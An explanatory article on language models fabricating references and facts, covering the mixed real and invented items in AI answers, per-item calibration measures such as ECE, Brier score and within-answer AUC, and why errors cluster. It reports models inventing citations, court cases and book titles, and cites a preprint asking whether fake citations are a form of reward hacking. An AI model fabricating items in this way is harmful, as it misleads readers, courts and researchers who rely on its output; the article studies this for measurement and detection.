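# Whether language models can tell which items in their own answers are real and which are made up

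## Answers that mix real and invented items

Large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests by writing new text, sometimes invent things, such as a journal article that nobody published or a court case that no court heard. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication. Invented items often appear alongside real ones. A user who asks for ten references may get six real ones and four that do not exist, all in the same format and the same confident tone. Researchers have studied whether the model has, or can learn to give, a separate and accurate confidence estimate for each item. They have looked for such estimates in the model's replies to follow-up questions, the agreement between its repeated answers, the confidence it states in its text, and the activity inside its network.

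In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a syndicated supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer, each with an author and a short description. According to the line-by-line check in Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI* (2025), the last five were real: *Bonjour Tristesse* by Françoise Sagan, *Beautiful Ruins* by Jess Walter, *Dandelion Wine* by Ray Bradbury, *Call Me By Your Name* by André Aciman and *Atonement* by Ian McEwan. The first ten were invented, but the list credited them to real novelists: *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende, *The Last Algorithm* to Andy Weir, *Nightshade Market* to Min Jin Lee, and the rest to seven others. Fortune (2025) reported that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted he had used AI and had not checked its output. He also said that the list was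 partly AI-generated, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), so some of the five real titles may not have come from a model.

Courts also see filings that mix real and invented cases. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of decisions about such filings, lists a Wisconsin appeal from August 2024 in which a woman without a lawyer cited eight new cases in her reply brief. The court could not find four of them. Her opponent suspected that she had used AI, and she did not respond to the suggestion.

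### How a model writes a citation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network consists of layers stacked on one another, and each layer holds a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state, which it computes from the hidden states of the layer below. From the topmost hidden state at the end of the text the network derives a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

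P(next token is v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is a setting called temperature, and lowering it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again.

If the text so far reads "Ray Bradbury, *Dandelion*", nearly all the probability should fall on "Wine", because that sequence appears many times in the training text. After "a new novel by Min Jin Lee called", hundreds of continuations are plausible and none stands out, but the model still has to pick one. It then builds the rest of the title from that first word.

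A language model on its own writes references token by token, without checking a catalogue. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model asked for references combines names common in a field, such as "Vaswani", with a likely venue, such as the conference NeurIPS, and the field's vocabulary. Citations follow rigid templates, so their form is easy to reproduce. A system with web search first gives the model retrieved pages, but the model may still write the author list and web address token by token. In both cases, the reader sees only the sampled tokens and not the probabilities and hidden states behind them, which might differ between a forced choice and an arbitrary one.

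### Items, and what makes one grounded

An item is one separately checkable entry in an answer, such as a cited paper, a name in a list or a single factual claim. Prose is not divided into entries, so researchers split it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, the newspaper's blurb for *The Longest Day* correctly credits Rumaan Alam with *Leave the World Behind*, but it also credits him with *The Longest Day*, which he did not write, and describes a plot about guests who cannot leave a holiday compound. Counted as a recommendation, the blurb is one fabricated item, but split into atomic claims it is a mixed answer, meaning one that contains both true and fabricated items.

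Whether an item is true is separate from whether the model learned it from its training data. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) calls items learned this way "grounded". Its example is the belief that people use 10% of their brains. A model that repeats this is wrong but hasn't invented it, because the claim appears in its training text. A model may also assemble a plausible title from stock phrases and happen to match a real paper that was not in its training data, in which case the title is real but ungrounded. Agrawal and colleagues found such lucky guesses to be quite rare among references, so checking that a paper exists comes close to checking that the model remembered it. Truth and grounding match less closely for ordinary factual claims, and a signal that reflects only what the model absorbed in training will rate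 the brain myth highly.

Few outsiders can search a model's training data, so Agrawal and colleagues searched the web instead. They had each model name five references on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model, and searched Bing for every title in quotation marks. They counted a title as grounded if the search returned any result and as hallucinated if it returned none. Four computer scientists also labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One person's labels matched the Bing results on all 100 titles, and the other three matched on 99% each. The method works because authors want people to find their papers and because titles are too specific to turn up by accident, so it would not work for a date of birth or a drug dose.

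Once an invented reference appears in print, it may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat it. Xu and colleagues warn about this loop, but there is little sign of it so far. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 passages from published papers, each containing a fabricated reference, removed the reference and asked models to supply one. When the models fabricated a reference, they generally made up a new one instead of repeating the printed one.

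### Half-true items

Many items combine real and invented details. The newspaper's reading list credited Brit Bennett with *Hurricane Season*, a title shared by several real books, none of which she wrote. Similarly, a legal answer may cite a real judgment but include a made-up quotation from it, a risk that the English High Court described in 2025 in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*.

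In academic references, models most often get the author list wrong. Topaz and colleagues collected 7,581 references in which the title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to it, either a DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for an article) or a PubMed database number. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those the team could evaluate. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the co-authors. Other references paired a real title with a different paper's identifier. For example, one model named a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue but gave the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

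Researchers disagree about whether a reference to a real work with some wrong details counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues accept a citation if its title closely matches that of an existing work, even if the other fields are wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, classifies a wrong venue, year or identifier as a type of hallucination. Denny and Prather (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, include misattributed authors and impossible page ranges alongside invented titles. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, counts 41 real works with faulty identifiers separately from fabrications. Wrong author names can also come from sources other than a model. One reference in the re-audit credited a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently a mangled form of the illustrator's name from automatically harvested records.

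The choice of rule can change the count a hundredfold. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search switched on, for the bibliographic records of 931 papers. BibTeX is the file format in which many scientists store references. The prompt supplied the title and one or two authors of a real paper, so the models had little occasion to invent a work from nothing, and the study mostly measures how well they fill in the rest. Of some 23,000 fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% missing, 3.5% partly correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% copied from some other work or version. The same 2,793 records look very different under different rules:

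| Rule for calling a record faulty | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field missing or wrong | 1,372 | 49.1% |
| At least three fields missing or wrong | 477 | 17.1% |
| At least three fields taken from a wrong source | 14 | 0.5% |

The top row is too strict to measure invention, since a missing issue number misleads nobody, while the bottom row is too lenient because it passes a record with one fabricated DOI. The results also depend on how strictly author names are matched. Rao and Callison-Burch measured author accuracy at 90.7% when only the first surname had to match and 79.6% when all of them did, though part of the drop came from accents and the formatting of compound surnames.

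In the biomedical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated only 13.0% of its references, but only 19.9% of its responses were correct in every field. About two thirds of its output was neither fabricated nor fully correct. Anyone who wants a confidence score for each item therefore has to define first what the score measures. A score that is well calibrated (it matches how often the items are right) for "this paper exists" may be far too high for "this reference is correct".

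### How often it happens

Early figures on fabricated references come from models that are long out of date. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a November 2026 preprint that quotes these numbers, adds that newer models fabricate references less often but still do it.

Xu and colleagues (February 2026) ran the largest test of plain lists. They asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for batches of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and checked 331,809 of the results against bibliographic databases and the web. Half were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.84% and GPT-5 at 50.92%. A manual check of 400 references labelled "invalid" confirmed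 392, so the labels are reliable. The ranking of models is less reliable. Grok 4 Fast's references in artificial intelligence were 100% invalid largely because it built its titles from pieces of the example papers in the prompt, which is a different fault from misremembering real papers.

At such rates, mixed answers are normal. If errors were independent, a model that invents 14% of its references would include at least one fake in 78% of its ten-item lists, and a model that invents half would mix real and fake references in almost every list. In practice, errors cluster by subject and date. DeepSeek's error rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the miscellaneous category. Across all models, 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025, a year that the training data for many of these models barely reached.

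The best figures for models closer to the end of 2026 come from Topaz and colleagues, who tested 26 models without web search in April and July 2026. The newest model was from May 2026. Overall, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. The five models that came out in 2026 did better: they made up the reference in 35.3% of their responses and gave a fully correct one in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses and got every field right in 48.1%. The test was hard because each prompt required a single complete reference, and the original reference for 50 of the 69 passages was fake, so there was no real original to recall. The percentages therefore do not show what share of an ordinary list would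 be fake.

Web search lowers the rates and changes the kinds of errors that occur. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) examined the web addresses that ten commercial systems of the 2024 and 2025 generations cited in answers to research questions. A dead address counted as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as hallucinated if it did not. By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses never existed, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. It cited 113 addresses per question on average, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so long reports do not necessarily have a higher rate of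 invented addresses.

Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the method can also overcount invented addresses, because the archive misses many pages that did exist. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar procedure, treats an address without an archived copy as only likely to be invented. Models also still rely on memory when they search. In the BibTeX study, the models searched for nearly every paper, yet field accuracy fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

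Some of these items end up in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and others in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, an average of about 1.4 per affected paper. A few papers had many more. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

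## What it means to be calibrated about each item

Someone with a list of ten references, four of them invented, needs ten separate numbers: for each entry, the chance that it is real. Call the items of an answer c_1 to c_n. Let y_i be 1 if item i is real and 0 if it is fabricated, and let p_i be its confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated at the level of items if, for every value v that they take,

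P(y_i = 1 | p_i = v) = v

Scores are calibrated about each item if, for example, 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are real. This definition applies to a large collection of items from many answers, because a single item is either real or not and one list of ten is too short for a test.

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, set the same target for prose. They split a response into atomic claims and want each claim's score to match the probability that evidence supports it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, score sentences instead, which avoids the splitting step. Because a sentence can be partly true, they replace the yes-or-no label y_i with a degree of correctness between 0 and 1.

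### Scores for whole answers and scores given in advance

Many methods produce one number for the whole answer, and its meaning is often unclear. For a list of ten references, 0.6 might mean that about six are real, or that there is a 60% chance that all ten are. If each reference independently had a 60% chance of being real, six would be real on average, but the chance that all ten are real would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

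Even a perfectly calibrated score for the whole answer is little help to a reader who has to check individual entries. Someone who learns that six of ten references are real still has to look up all ten. Abbasli and colleagues describe a response with three correct claims and one wrong one, where a confidence of 0.7 in the response doesn't show which sentence to trust. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable" for this reason.

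*CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single uncertainty score can hide large differences in how well supported the parts of an answer are. Its example uses four one-sentence answers to the question of who founded Apple. An existing method gave all four nearly the same uncertainty, between 0.81 and 0.835. *CLUE* instead breaks the answers into separate pieces of information and measures how strongly the sampled answers support each piece, on a scale where 0 means full support from every sample. The names of the three founders scored 0.004, the founding year 0.175 and the sale of Ronald Wayne's stake 7.965. Wayne did sell his stake, and the score for that detail is high because few samples mentioned it.

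A model can also estimate, before writing anything, whether it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this quantity P(IK), for "I know", in 2022, and used P(True) for the probability that a particular answer, once written, is true. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty, which depends only on the question, from confidence, which also depends on the specific output. An estimate made in advance can show a user that the model knows little about a subject, but it cannot distinguish between the entries in a list, because it is the same number for all of them.

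### Calibration error, Brier score and AUC

Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a set of scores ranks real items above fabricated ones. Three commonly used measures respond differently to these two properties.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with the observed share of real items. The researcher sorts all N items into bins by score, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. For each bin B_b, conf(B_b) is the average score and acc(B_b) is the share of real items:

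ECE = Σ_b (|B_b| / N) × |acc(B_b) − conf(B_b)|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the truth:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better for both measures. If an item has a true chance q of being real, the expected Brier score for a stated probability p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

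AUC measures discrimination alone. Take every pair of one real and one fabricated item. The pair counts 1 if the real item has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. With R real and F fabricated items,

AUC = (1 / (R × F)) Σ_(i real) Σ_(j fabricated) [1(p_i > p_j) + ½ × 1(p_i = p_j)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score changes nothing.

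Suppose a typical answer contains six real references and four invented ones. Model A gives every reference a 0.6 probability of being real. Model B gives the real ones 0.9 and the invented ones 0.2.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.022 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

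Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the fake references. Model B is worse calibrated, because the references it scores 0.9 are all real and those it scores 0.2 are all fake, yet its scores identify the four entries to remove.

An identity that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why Model B has the better Brier score. When all the items in a bin have the same score, the Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the share of real items in each bin departs from the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus that share, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model A and 0.022 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.022 for Model B. Model B has the highest possible resolution, which far outweighs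 its small reliability error.

Model B's fault is also easy to fix. Anyone with a sample of checked references can see that 0.9 should be 1 and 0.2 should be 0, and relabel the scores. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it gives real and invented items the same score. Standard recalibration methods, such as temperature scaling and Platt scaling, stretch or shift the scores but normally keep their order. For one whole-answer baseline, Abbasli and colleagues tested the small model Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.241 to 0.057 but left its AUC at 0.554.

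Recalibration can make the ranking worse. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested a method that replaces each score with the share of correct items in its bin. This method had the lowest calibration error of those compared, but it harmed the ranking. One likely reason is that all items in the same bin get the same score.

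In real systems too, a well-calibrated score can be poor at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring sentences that Llama 3 8B wrote about people, places and things from real chatbot conversations. When they asked the model for scores, the calibration error was low, at 0.060, but the rank correlation between score and correctness was only 0.09. LUQ, a method that compares repeated answers, had a calibration error of 0.215 and a rank correlation of 0.57. Asking the model had the better Brier score, 0.108 against 0.145, so the Brier score doesn't always identify the method that is better at finding errors. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of confidence signal had calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but the signal based on consensus had more than twice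 the resolution of the model's stated confidence. The signals did not all cover the same questions, which weakens the comparison.

Calibration error also depends heavily on how often the model is right. A model that gives every item a confidence of 0.9 has a calibration error of 0.3 when 60% of its items are correct and 0.1 when 80% are. Amit and colleagues found this effect when they compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions were better calibrated, which was explained by their higher accuracy, but they were worse at ranking correct items above incorrect ones.

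Calibration still matters when someone acts on a fixed threshold. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on medical examination questions. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low, so a rule that set aside every answer below 0.90 would set aside 37 answers in Spanish, of which only three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which only four were wrong. Another model, Microsoft-Decision-1, was badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.331, but it had an AUC of 0.811, so its scores could still put answers in a useful order for checking.

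### Hard topics and invented items

A high AUC can also mislead, depending on which items it compares. Suppose a model answers two requests. On an easy topic, it gives nine real references and one invented one, all with a score of 0.9. On a hard topic, it gives one real reference and nine invented ones, all with a score of 0.1.

Together the two lists hold ten real and ten invented references, which makes 100 pairs of one real and one invented reference. In 81 pairs, the real reference is from the easy list and the invented one is from the hard list, so the real one scores higher. In 18 pairs, both references are from the same list, so they tie and count half. In the last pair, the real reference is from the hard list and the invented one is from the easy list, so the real one scores lower. The pooled AUC, computed over items from all answers together, is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The within-answer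 AUC, which compares only items in the same answer, is 0.5. The score detects hard topics but does not distinguish real references from invented ones within a list.

The other two measures do not reveal this problem. Nine of the ten items scored 0.9 are real, and so is one of the ten scored 0.1, so the calibration error is 0, both overall and within each list. The Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for scoring every item 0.5. A model could get these results by judging the topic before writing any references.

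Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the relation between the two kinds of AUC:

AUC_pooled = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of real–fabricated pairs in which both items come from the same answer, and AUC_between is the AUC over the remaining pairs. Bulut derived the formula for repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem, but it holds for any grouping. In the example, λ is 0.18 and AUC_between is 81/82, or about 0.99. A score that depends only on the request has a within-answer AUC of exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

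In larger data sets, λ is close to zero. With 100 easy and 100 hard topics of the same kind, only 1,800 of a million pairs come from a single answer, so λ is 0.0018. If the score ranked all of those pairs perfectly and the comparisons between answers stayed the same, the pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.001. A high pooled AUC may therefore come from skill at spotting invented items, skill at spotting hard topics, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the pooled AUC alone.

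Most published figures pool claims from different answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, asked the model DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. It reported an AUC of 0.884 on the 88 claims whose truth could be decided, only five of which were false. The AUC compares each false claim with each true one, which makes 415 pairs. Each false claim shares its answer with at most four true ones, so at most 20 of those pairs come from the same biography.

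With so few false items, a handful of wrong labels could change the result. A second model first marked 20 of the claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but Meyer and colleagues read these by hand and changed 15 of the labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". Amit and colleagues calculate that, in a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, random labelling errors lower the AUC by about the share of wrong labels times (2 × AUC − 1). With 10% of labels wrong, a score that separates correct from incorrect items perfectly would appear to have an AUC of 0.90.

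Studies that separate the two comparisons often find a large gap, though most compare several answers to one question rather than several items in one answer. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses signals inside the network to predict whether an attempt at a mathematics problem will succeed. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.849 when all attempts were pooled, but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the text of the attempt had an AUC of 0.873.

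*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures based on token probabilities with five models, on mathematics and science questions. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, the measure was better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, telling right from wrong answers to the same question was close to chance. Information about difficulty was available early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

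The gap is sometimes small. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports both figures for three detectors. On TyDiQA-GP, the two figures were close for all three. On TruthfulQA, the figure for one detector, HARP, fell noticeably more than the figures for the other two when the comparison was limited to answers to the same question.

Amit and colleagues report the AUC within a single long answer, which they call micro-AUROC. They built six tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying matrices, translating a DNA sequence letter by letter and listing all the animals mentioned in a passage, so a program can mark every number, letter or word as right or wrong. They tested more than 50 models and took confidence mainly from token probabilities. For many models, the within-answer AUC was between 0.45 and 0.7, which is little better than guessing.

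This result is discouraging, but it may not carry over to references. The models had to compute these items or find them in the prompt, whereas a model without web search produces references from memory. The marking also depends on position, so if a model leaves out one animal, every later animal moves up a place and counts as wrong, even though it appears in the passage. A confidence score for the word itself could hardly reveal that kind of error. Amit and colleagues use the pooled AUC for whole lines, such as the row of a matrix, as their main measure of ranking. Within-answer figures for recalled facts remain scarce, so a pooled AUC for references or biographical claims is best read as measuring something broader than whether a model can tell which item in a particular list is fake.

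### Why the items of one answer are not independent

The items in one answer share a topic, a prompt and a stretch of text, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Calibration of each item does not capture this. For example, ten references might each have a calibrated 90% chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are real is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If they are either all real or all fake, it is 90%. The item scores are the same in both cases, so a court would need more than these scores to judge how likely it is that every reference in a filing is real.

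Checking one item therefore also gives the reader evidence about the others. Suppose half of all topics are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one, and the reader doesn't know which kind this one is. Before any check, each reference has a 50% chance of being real. If the first one is invented, the topic is hard with probability 0.9, and the chance that the next reference is real falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

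Shared difficulty is only part of the explanation, because each item also becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next one. In the tasks of Amit and colleagues, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. To test whether this was simply because some requests are harder, they ran an experiment on the DNA task. They took a model's own unfinished answer, changed some correct letters to wrong ones or some wrong letters to correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. The correct letter in this task depends only on the input, not on the letters before it, so any change in accuracy had to come from the effect of the earlier letters on the model. Accuracy did change, and adding errors lowered it more than removing them raised it. The correctness of the whole preceding answer also mattered more than that of the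 last ten letters.

Dependence also makes experiments less precise than their item counts suggest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of items per answer and ρ is the correlation between items of the same answer. For an even mix of the easy and hard topics above, ρ is 0.64. A thousand references from 100 lists of ten would give an estimate of the overall share of real references only about as precise as one from 148 independent references. Treating every item as a separate observation therefore makes error margins too narrow, which researchers can avoid by resampling whole answers.

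## Why one answer contains both kinds of item

Models make more factual errors in long answers than in short ones, and researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is error propagation, or snowballing, in which a false statement leads to more false statements because the model builds on what it has already written. The second is long context, meaning that accuracy becomes harder to maintain as the text grows, even if everything in it is true. The third is facts exhaustion, in which the model gives its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable material later. If facts exhaustion is the main cause, true and false items differ in how well the model learned them, and a confidence score for each item might detect that difference.

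### Longer biographies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested all three explanations on GPT-4o. They asked for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each biography into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any claim Wikipedia did not support. On a sample of 786 claims, the program agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.31% of the time.

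The share of supported claims in biographies was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a 500-word biography were a 100-word one with 400 words added, the added part would be about 89.5% accurate, which is lower than the 90.5% average for the whole biography. Random sampling cannot explain the errors, because the model always took the most probable token.

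To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim x_t in a biography of N claims as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the errors at one position match those k claims later:

r_k = Σ_(t=1 to N−k) (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄) / Σ_(t=1 to N) (x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the biography's own error rate, so the measure accounts for some people being harder to write about than others. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and statistically indistinguishable from zero for claims further apart.

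They also planted errors by changing a detail in the first sentence of each biography and having the model continue from the altered version. For instance, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Supported claims | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered opening | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

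The planted error had almost no effect on what followed. But the test was mild, because most claims in the altered sentences were still true and a wrong birthday has little bearing on the rest of a biography. An invented profession might have a larger effect.

In the long-context test, the model wrote a section on the person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career, and only the career section was scored. Its accuracy went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

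The test of facts exhaustion compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two topics, so the model had to go twice as deep into a topic when it had only one. For early life and personal life, accuracy was 82.49% with one topic per answer and 85.35% with two. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains, the smallest being 2.25 points. In one example, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the start of his service as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh, while the 200-word version falsely gives 2009.

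Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the primary cause. They tested only an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and inferred exhaustion from its output because they could not inspect its stored knowledge. The result also doesn't show that the model ranks facts by reliability before writing. People usually put the best-known facts first in a biography, and a model could learn that order by imitation.

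### Declines that exhaustion does not explain

Accuracy also falls over the course of an answer when the prompt sets the order of the facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) examined prompts that requested several facts at once. Accuracy fell by about 5% with each later position in the request, and it was lower after a run of errors. Almost all the models did better when each question came separately, so they knew some of the facts they failed to give in the longer answer.

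Summaries show a similar decline, even though the model has the source document in its prompt and doesn't need to recall the facts. According to *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), earlier research on Llama 3.1 8B found an accuracy of 0.75 in the last fifth of a summary, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 in the parts before it.

The strongest evidence for error propagation is the DNA experiment by Amit and colleagues, in which changing earlier letters changed the accuracy of later ones. Unlike in the biography test, the model had to keep its place in a sequence, which earlier mistakes can disrupt, and the changes could affect many letters instead of one detail. A list of references is more like a biography, because no entry depends logically on the one before. But the biography test used only one false birthday, so it does not cover a list that already contains several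 invented entries.

### Questions with a complete list of answers

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 questions whose complete answers have 3 to 10 entries. Human annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables. One question was which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The correct answers are *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. One response included three of these but replaced *Kanarie* with *Wonderlus*, a real film that was nominated in 2017 but did not win. The errors *ListQA* counts therefore include real items that are wrong answers, as well as invented items.

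To score a response, a program first measures the word overlap between every entry in it and every entry in the reference answer. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap, a method called optimal assignment, so the order of the entries does not matter. A separate language model judges whether each pair matches in meaning, and any unpaired entry in the response counts as wrong. If C of the M entries given are right and the reference has N entries, precision is C/M, recall is C/N, and the score combines them:

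F1 = 2C / (M + N)

The film response scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

GPT-5.4 scored highest without extended reasoning before the answer, at 36.5%. It scored 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists that also required details about each entry. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%. Supplying the Wikipedia page behind each question helped far more than reasoning did, raising the scores of the nine models tested this way by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 34.6% to 84.7%. Most of its errors therefore came from knowledge it lacked or could not recall, rather than from difficulty in putting a list together.

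List length had a modest effect. Models typically scored 1 to 3 points higher on questions with three correct entries than on those with more, and scores were fairly stable between four and eight entries. This is compatible with facts exhaustion, because Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared different questions rather than early and late entries in the same answer. Many responses were also not mixed. Most models scored zero on a large share of questions, and the strongest reasoning models tended to answer a question either well or not at all.

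### The effect of asking for ten

Someone who asks for ten references usually doesn't know how many the model can recall, and asking for more doesn't help it recall more. Suppose a model can give six references that each have a 95% chance of being real, and any further ones have only a 20% chance. If it stops at six, 95% of the list will be real on average. If it continues to ten, the expected share falls to (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.20) / 10, or 65%. Once the model has written "7." in a numbered list, almost the only plausible continuation is another entry.

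ListQA's prompt tells the model that every answer has 3 to 10 entries, and a separate format score is zero for any list with fewer than three. So one response to a question about Dua Lipa's award nominations received a format score of zero, even though it gave two of the four correct entries and nothing false.

The direct evidence on asking for more items is less clear. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references and found that the number had no effect. Perhaps 30 references do not exhaust what a model has learned about an area of computer science. Or the models may have run short of reliable references before the tenth, since half of all the references were invalid.

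### Facts that appear once in training

Even a model trained only on true statements may generate false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often this happens under five assumptions:

1. Each training document contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true.
2. The facts are arbitrary, so nobody can work out one from the others. An example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is not arbitrary, because rules determine the answers.
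3. There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
4. After training, all the statements that did not appear in the data are equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the theorem allows limited differences.
5. The model is calibrated in a special sense: statements that it generates with a given probability appear equally often, on average, in natural text.

The proof starts from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once in the sample is close to the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training documents appear only once, about 20% of the facts in future documents will be ones that the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell which of these are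 true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. With n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated and possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, at least about 19% of its statements will be false.

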